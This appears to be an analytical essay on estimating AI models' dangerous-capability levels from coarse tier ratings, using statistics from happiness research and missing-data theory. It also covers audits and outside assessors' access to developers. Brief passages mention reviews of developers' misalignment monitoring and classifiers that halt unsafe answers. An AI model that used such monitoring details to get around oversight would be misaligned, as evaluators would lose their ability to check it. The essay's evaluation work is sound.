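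If we assume nothing about the shape of the distributions, we can rank two developers' mean scores from three tiers only when the pattern is extreme. Developer A certainly has the higher mean only if none of its models are below High, none of B's are Critical, and A's share at Critical is at least as large as B's share at High. Otherwise, unseen differences in scores within the tiers could reverse the order. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested the equivalent condition on nine well-known findings about happiness, and none met it.

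They then assumed normal distributions and looked for rescalings that would reverse each finding. One finding was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that rising national income has not made people happier. In American data, average happiness fell slightly as income rose. A moderately skewed rescaling removed the decline, and a more skewed one turned it into a statistically significant increase.

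Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups of people used the same cut-offs between answers, and rejected that hypothesis every time. The test needs at least four possible answers. With three, a happier group looks the same as one with a lower standard for calling itself happy. Likewise, an analyst who has only three ratings (below High, High and Critical) cannot distinguish stronger models from laxer cut-offs. OpenAI's old scale had four tiers (Low, Medium, High and Critical), so it would have allowed such a test if other developers had used the same tiers and enough models had received ratings.

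One reply is to compare medians. Chen, Oparina and Powdthavee (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, point out that standard software can already do this. Without assuming a particular distribution, they found that the Easterlin paradox holds for median happiness in the United States. In the example, B's median score is 0.2 and A's is 0, and B stays ahead under every rescaling that preserves the order of the models. But both medians are below High, so an analyst who has only the tiers must assume something about the distribution of scores to tell which is higher.

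Another reply is that the reversals require people to use survey scales in implausible ways. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ran experiments on how people interpret such scales and found that most treat the steps as roughly equal. They also re-estimated more than 28,000 coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60% changed sign under some rescaling that kept the answers in order, but only about 25% under a plausible one. Very precise estimates usually kept their sign. The relative sizes of effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, changed much more easily.

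This is some comfort for happiness researchers, but it carries over poorly to AI tiers. Kaiser and Lepinteur could ask people how they used the scale, whereas nobody has shown that the step from High to Critical is about as large as the one before it. The developers' definitions describe kinds of harm and give no reason to think that it is. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unequal spacing from 0 (all steps are equal) to 1 (a single step spans the entire scale). The two developers who changed places when Critical counted as 3 tie when it counts as 2.5, a departure from equal steps of only 0.2 on this measure.

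### Combining two tiers into one rating

Some organisations combine tiers for different quantities instead of averaging tiers across models. With a risk matrix, they rate a hazard's likelihood and severity, then look up its priority in a table. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

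Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a single cut-off at 0.5. A hazard is Medium if it is above the cut-off on one of them and Low if it is below on both. A hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is Medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both is Low, although its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as high. Cox showed that if probability and severity always add up to 0.75, every Medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix.

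The matrix does so badly because the more severe hazards are less likely. AI risk may well follow this pattern, since developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models. A table that combined a capability tier with a tier for the chance of misuse could therefore rank models in the wrong order, even if both tiers were correct. An analyst who has estimates of both quantities should multiply them before sorting the results into tiers.

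### Where tiers work well

Tiers suit decisions that change at the cut-off. If a developer must add certain safeguards to every model at or above c₁, it needs to know only which side of c₁ each model is on, not the mean or spread of the models' scores. The number of models at High or above also helps with planning, for instance in estimating how many need stronger security.

Models in the same tier may still need different safeguards. OpenAI adapted its protections to each of the three GPT-5.6 models, although all three had the same High ratings. It deployed Sol and Terra with new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway. Developers can use the tier to set a minimum level of protection, and the detailed test results to decide where more is justified.

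If ratings are correct and use the same cut-offs, a model rated Critical in one area is more capable in that area than a model rated High, however the scale is stretched. Tiers can also show roughly when a developer's models crossed a cut-off. OpenAI's models reached High in cybersecurity after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and no later than GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither conclusion requires averaging tiers or assuming a normal curve.

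Shares can also be informative if an analyst compares them at every cut-off. With cut-offs at −0.5 and 1, B has more models above the first and A has more above the second. An analyst who used only one cut-off would have concluded that A or B was ahead, but comparing both correctly suggests that A's scores are more spread out.

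## Estimating capability when the coarsening depends on the score

Ordered probit, like every method based on the face-value likelihood, can give wrong results when an evaluator's choice of report depends on where the score lies within the reported set. An analyst can rarely tell from the ratings alone whether the choice depends on the score in this way, so she has to find other information or accept a wider range of answers.

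### Can the ratings reveal the problem?

In an example from Jaeger, a record of ten coin tosses shows four heads, two tails and four blanks. If the blanks are tosses where the coin rolled off the table, they don't depend on the result, and the best estimate of the chance of heads is 4/6, or 67%. But the coin may have been an Irish euro, and one of the record keepers may have left a blank whenever the harp came up, not knowing whether it was heads or tails. In that case, if the harp side is tails, all four blanks are tails and the best estimate from the same record is 4/10, or 40%.

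Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that this problem is general. If the number of possible scores is finite, then for any set of reports, some distribution of scores and some coarsened-at-random (CAR) mechanism would produce those reports in exactly the same proportions. They summarised the result as "CAR is everything", according to Grünwald and Halpern. Collecting more ratings therefore cannot refute CAR without further assumptions.

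The perfect fit can require an implausible distribution. The earlier evaluator ruled out 42 of 100 models, was undecided about 58 and declared none above the threshold. CAR fits her ratings if no model is above the threshold and she was undecided about a random 58% of them. Grünwald and Halpern replied that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because it can force an analyst to give zero probability to something she had thought possible. An analyst can reject CAR here if she is sure that at least one of the 100 models is above the threshold, but she can't have learned from the ratings that one is.

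*Non-ignorable Missing Data* (Robins, 2015) states a version of the theorem for missing data in which every case has some chance of a complete record. CAR then fits any data and determines a single distribution for the true values. Assuming CAR is therefore convenient but risky, because the analyst always gets one answer that fits perfectly, even if it is wrong.

### Tests that use extra information

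CAR becomes testable if the analyst knows more about which reports are possible. *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption* (Cator, 2004) considers patients who each visit a doctor once. The doctor records the date and whether the patient already has a certain disease, so the record shows only whether the disease began before or after the visit. For these data, CAR means that the time of the visit is independent of the time of onset.

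Divide the period of the study at its midpoint. Let a be the share of patients who visit in the first half and are already ill, and b the share who visit in the second half and are still healthy. The patients in a had both an early visit and an early onset, and those in b had both a late visit and a late onset. If visits and onsets are independent, then

a × b ≤ P(early visit) × P(late visit) × P(early onset) × P(late onset) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

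A larger product is evidence against CAR.

The same test would have detected the error in the earlier example of two developers with different cut-offs. Developer A, with the lower cut-off, placed 60 of its 100 models below it. Developer B, with the higher cut-off, placed 60 of its 100 models above it. Each group of 60 is 30% of the 200 models, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is more than 1/16. More directly, if the choice of cut-off had nothing to do with the scores, A's ratings would imply that about 60% of all models are at level 1, and B's would imply that about 60% are at level 3, which cannot both be true.

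The theorem of Gill and colleagues still provides a CAR model that fits these ratings. It puts half the AI models at level 1, half at level 3 and none at level 2. Any AI model at level 2 would be reported as {1, 2} 40% of the time, as {2, 3} 40% of the time and as exactly {2} the other 20%. But neither developer's scale has a rating that means "exactly level 2", so an analyst who knows the scales can reject this CAR model. Cator likewise notes that the theorem for finite sets depends on treating every non-empty set of values as a possible report.

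With 100 models from each developer, the total of 120% is almost three standard errors above 100%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the figures were six out of ten from each, the total would be less than one standard error above 100%. Few developers have rated enough models for such a test to be convincing.

Cator also stresses that the data can sometimes refute CAR but never verify it. Suppose the two developers swapped cut-offs, so that the one with stronger models used the lower cut-off. That developer would place 10 of its models below the lower cut-off, and the other would place 10 of its models above the higher one. These ratings are consistent with CAR and suggest that 80% of all models are at level 2, although the true share is 30%. For right-censored data, such as results from runs cut short by different budgets, Cator confirms that no pattern of results can count against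 CAR.

Jaeger's test, which he proposed in 2006, gets its extra information from assumptions about the scores. It compares the best fit under CAR with the best fit when the coarsening mechanism can be anything at all. One of his examples can be restated as ratings of 100 models in two areas:

| | Above in biology | Below in biology | Biology result not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above in cybersecurity | 5 | 0 | 45 |
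| Below in cybersecurity | 10 | 40 | 0 |

If results in the two areas are independent and CAR holds, the best estimate of the share above the threshold in biology is 15 of the 55 published results, or 27%. This fits the data badly, because all five published biology results for the models strong in cybersecurity are "above".

Jaeger's alternative method fills in the missing results so that they agree as closely as possible with the current estimate, re-estimates the share from the completed data, and repeats. Its final estimate is 20%. At that share, the developer would have withheld all 40 "below" results for these models and 5 of the 10 "above" results. This explanation fits the 100 reports perfectly and makes them about 1,300 times as probable as the CAR explanation does.

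But the result is evidence only against CAR and independence holding together. If every model that is strong in cybersecurity is also strong in biology, the developer may have withheld 90% of these models' biology results at random, and CAR again fits the data perfectly. Since models that are strong in one area are often strong in others, an analyst should probably doubt independence first. Jaeger also lists practical difficulties, including how to compute the likelihood ratio and how large it must be before the analyst rejects CAR.

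### Modelling the evaluator's choices

An analyst who suspects that CAR fails can model the choice of report together with the scores. She picks a distribution for the scores and a formula for the probability of each report given the score, then finds the parameter values that make the actual reports most likely. This gives her an estimate of the score distribution and a set of probable scores for each model whose exact score is hidden.

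In this invented example, a developer has 400 models in the High tier, with scores from 1 to 4. It publishes exact scores for 200 of them: 80 at score 1, 60 at score 2, 40 at score 3 and 20 at score 4. For the other 200 it says only "High". The analyst assumes that the chance of withholding is βs for a model with score s. To estimate how many models have each score, she divides the number published by 1 − βs. The four estimates must add up to 400:

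80/(1 − β) + 60/(1 − 2β) + 40/(1 − 3β) + 20/(1 − 4β) = 400.

The solution is β = 0.2, which gives 100 models at each score and an average of 2.5. Other formulas fit the same reports equally well.

| Assumed chance of withholding | Estimated models at scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the score | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 2.50 |
| The same for every score (CAR) | 160, 120, 80, 40 | 2.00 |
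| Proportional to 5 minus the score | 207, 111, 58, 24 | 1.74 |

We can't tell from the reports which of these assumptions is right. Robins criticises analyses that depend on formulas in this way. He argues that the formulas usually don't come from knowledge of the subject, so it is a bad idea to let their shape determine the answer.

Other measurements can make a joint model more credible. *Inference from Coarse Data via Multiple Imputation* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1990) used them to study Tanzanian children whose recorded ages clustered at whole and half years. A recorded age of 24 months might be exact, or rounded to the nearest half-year or year, so the record did not show which set of ages it stood for. Heitjan and Rubin related true age to the recorded age, sex and body measurements. They then drew several plausible true ages for each child, analysed each completed data set, and compared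 the results with those from a simpler model.

For AI models, scores on public benchmarks could serve the same purpose as the body measurements. If the 200 models with a bare "High" do about as well on those benchmarks as the models with a published score of 3, the developer probably withholds higher scores more often. The analyst still has to assume that a given benchmark result implies the same dangerous capability whether or not the developer publishes the model's capability score. This assumption is false if the developer withholds scores for models that are unusually dangerous for their general ability.

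### Bounds on shares and averages

An analyst can bound the share of models above a threshold without assuming anything about the evaluator's choices. She needs only the set of scores that each report allows, as with the worst-case bounds on a single test score. The lower bound is the share of models that must be above the threshold, and the upper bound is the share that could be. For the 42 cleared and 58 undecided models, the bounds are 0% and 58%.

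She bounds an average by computing it first with the lowest score each report allows and then with the highest. In the example with 400 models, counting every bare "High" as 1 gives an average of 1.5, and counting each as 4 gives 3.0. All three averages in the table necessarily fall within this range.

Charles Manski and Elie Tamer extended this approach to relationships between variables in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome* (2002). Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a model with a latent score of 3 can guide a novice through a laboratory task. Models with a reported score of {1, 2} succeed in 10% of trials, and those with {3, 4} succeed in 40%. If success never becomes less likely as the latent score rises, the success rate at a latent score of 3 must be between 10% and 40%.

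Manski and Tamer's result also requires that, given the true score, the reported range gives no further information about the outcome. This condition would fail if the evaluator had seen the laboratory results before choosing which range to report.

Bounds on a trend are wider than bounds on a single year. Suppose that in the year after the 42 and 58 ratings, the evaluator rates another 100 models, ruling out 30, declaring 20 above the threshold and remaining undecided about 50. The share above the threshold is then between 20% and 70%, compared with 0% to 58% the year before. It could have risen by as much as 70 percentage points or fallen by as much as 38, so the analyst can't tell whether it rose or fell.

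We can narrow the range by assuming that each new model in a developer's main series is at least as capable as the one before. Then every model older than one that the evaluator ruled out must also be below the threshold. If 20 of the 58 undecided ratings belong to such older models, the upper bound falls from 58% to 38%. The assumption is usually plausible within one series, though less so between a large model and a later, cheaper one.

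### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst can show how the estimate depends on one unknown quantity, rather than giving only the ends of the range. Robins recommends choosing a quantity that cannot be determined from the data, computing the estimate under each plausible value, and plotting the results. He considers it a strength that the method requires assuming a value, because this makes clear what remains unknown after analyzing the data.

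For the 42 and 58 ratings, a natural choice is q, the chance that the evaluator is undecided about a model that is really below the threshold. If p is the share of models above it, the evaluator rules out a share (1 − p)(1 − q) of all models. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives

p = 1 − 0.42/(1 − q).

| Chance of indecision about a model below the threshold (q) | Estimated share above the threshold (p) |
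|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 47.5% |
| 0.40 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 16% |
| 0.58 | 0% |

A journalist who counts every undecided model as High assumes that q is 0, and a statistician who uses the face-value likelihood in effect assumes that it is 0.58. The estimate is also more sensitive to q when q is higher. Raising q from 0 to 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 0.4 points, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by about 1.7.

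The evaluator could help readers narrow down q by applying her usual procedure to old models that everyone agrees are far below the threshold. If she is undecided about a fifth of them, q is probably at least 0.2, because models closer to the threshold should be harder to clear. The share above the threshold would then be at most 47.5%. She would have to rate the old models without knowing which models they were, because otherwise she might clear them on reputation alone.

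When the evaluator also declares some models above the threshold, she can be undecided at different rates on the two sides. Take the earlier case in which she ruled out 42 models, declared 6 and was undecided about 52. Let ω be the odds that she is undecided about a model above the threshold divided by the odds that she is undecided about one below it. The odds are (p − 0.06)/0.06 above and (0.58 − p)/0.42 below, so

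p = (0.42 + 0.58ω)/(7 + ω).

Under CAR, ω is 1 and the estimate is 12.5%. If ω is 2 the estimate is 17.6%, and if ω is 6 it is 30%, which was the true share in that example. Robins calls a sensitivity parameter on the odds-ratio scale "lousy" because experts find it hard to suggest a range for it. People who know an evaluator's work could more easily guess how often she fails to clear a safe model.

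In *A Simple Local Sensitivity Analysis Tool for Nonignorable Coarsening* (2006), Jiameng Zhang and Daniel Heitjan proposed an index that measures how quickly an estimate would start to change if the coarsening departed slightly from CAR. The analyst can calculate it by fitting only the simpler CAR model.

In the example with 6 declared models, the estimate initially rises by 5.7 percentage points for each unit of ln ω, and its standard error under CAR is about 4.8 points. An ω of roughly 2.3 would therefore shift the estimate by about one standard error, and an evaluator could easily be that uneven without noticing.

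The index is reliable only near CAR. When ω is 2, it predicts an estimate of 16.4%, close to the exact 17.6%, but when ω is 6, it predicts 22.7%, well short of the exact 30%. The index is useful for quickly checking whether CAR matters for a given estimate, and if it does, the analyst should work out the full curve.

### Auditing a random sample

The most convincing remedy is to collect the missing information. An outside assessor picks some of the undecided models at random and studies each one closely enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on. She doesn't need to know why the evaluator was undecided, because a random sample represents all the undecided models.

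If she audits 15 of the 58 undecided models and finds 8 above the threshold, the estimated share of all models above it is

0.58 × 8/15 ≈ 31%.

The standard error is 0.58 × √(0.533 × 0.467/15), or about 7.5 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 16% to 46%, much narrower than the 0% to 58% range from the ratings alone. If the analyst cares only about these 100 models, and not about others like them, the interval narrows to 18% to 44%, because the assessor has examined more than a quarter of the undecided models. An interval of 10 points either side would take about 32 audits, or about 21 if only these 100 models matter.

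The audit also gives an estimate of q for use in later years. If 7 of the 15 undecided models are below the threshold, about 27 of all 58 undecided models are. The evaluator was undecided about roughly 27 of the 69 models below the threshold, so q is about 39%. This estimate is useful only while her tests and standards stay the same. If her tests become too easy for newer models, q will rise.

An audit of undecided models can't reveal mistakes among the 42 models that the assessor ruled out, so she should sample some of those too. A small sample gives limited reassurance, though. If she checks 10 and finds none above the threshold, up to 26% of the 42 (about 11 models) could still be above it at the usual 95% confidence level.

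Even a thorough study is sometimes inconclusive, especially in biology, where the decisive experiment would be unethical. Suppose the 15 audits find 8 models above the threshold and 4 below, and leave 3 unresolved. The estimated share is then between 31% and 43%, before allowing for sampling error. The audit still removes most of the uncertainty about the evaluator's habits, and the uncertainty it leaves about three models is smaller.

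The developer must not choose which models the assessor studies, and the assessor should publish how many she selected and how many she finished studying. If a developer can cancel an audit that is going badly, the completed audits are no longer a random sample. A real developer may have only a few undecided models, and then the assessor should study them all.

### What outside assessors could see in late 2026

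Such an audit would have been difficult to arrange until recently because outsiders had too little access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

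An earlier METR review shows why such access matters. Jurkovic and colleagues thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after they saw the examples withheld from the public. They worked under older terms without this wider access, had only the internal version of the August Risk Report, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

If Anthropic's omissions were unrelated to how well its monitoring worked, the omitted examples would have been about as likely to improve the reviewers' opinion as to worsen it. The reviewers' finding is therefore some evidence that omissions can be informative. But it is a single case about misalignment risk, so it does not show that Anthropic's capability tiers have the same problem.

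Even when an assessor has good access, the public may not get the details. In its study of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR found it hard to describe some of the company's redactions without revealing what they covered. An audit of tiers, however, would require the assessor to publish only a few counts, such as 8 out of 15 above the threshold. Those counts would be much less useful to a competitor than the evidence behind them.

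In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on November 16 with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access of an employee. These first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, according to the passages he quotes, and none of them audits the company's capability tiers.

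METR's part comes closest to what such an audit would need. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can sample relevant checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It plans to look for misaligned behaviour and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. If it also tested some randomly chosen checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, readers could compare its results with OpenAI's.

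Some of the other terms would bias an audit of tiers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If these tend to be OpenAI's strongest models, results published under these terms would underrepresent high scores. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests.

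Transluce will reduce this problem by reporting which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI has similarly agreed to let Apollo Research, whose team of six will work inside the company for four months, explain the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

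Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. An analyst can learn about the coarsening mechanism from these disclosures. She doesn't learn the hidden fact, but she knows that a gap exists and who created it.

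### What evaluators should publish with a rating

Most of these methods need only a few facts that evaluators already have.

| What to publish | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| The range of scores consistent with each rating | Calculate bounds, or write down the correct likelihood |
| The cut-offs and the date each version took effect | Compare ratings between years and developers |
| The rules for stopping, skipping or retiring tests | Judge whether a missing result depends on unpublished evidence |
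| The numbers of right, wrong and refused answers, by subject | Bound the test score or correct it for refusals |
| The reason for each undecided rating | Judge whether indecision is more likely for stronger models |

Developers already publish some of this. OpenAI scored Astra's refusals both as failures and as successes, and Anthropic's August Risk Report has separate sections on changes to the company's thresholds, the dates covered and the scope of redactions. The reasons for individual ratings are harder to find in one place.

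Those reasons can change how much confidence a rating deserves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A reader who knew only the conclusion might have assumed it came from a large set of tests.

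Knowing why ratings are undecided can also narrow an estimate without further testing. Suppose the evaluator with 58 undecided models explains that she ran out of time on 20 of them, which she had chosen by lot to test last, and that the other 38 had reached the ceiling of her tests. Because the draw did not depend on capability, an analyst can leave out those 20 models and treat the remaining 80 as representative. The evaluator ruled out 42 of these, so at most 38 of the 80 are above the threshold. This lowers the highest possible share of models above the threshold from 58% to 47.5%.

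A short list of standard reasons would be enough for this. It might include a lack of time, tests that had become too easy, conflicting results, and existing safeguards that made a firm answer less urgent. An evaluator could give one of these reasons even when she has to keep the test questions and the model's answers secret.
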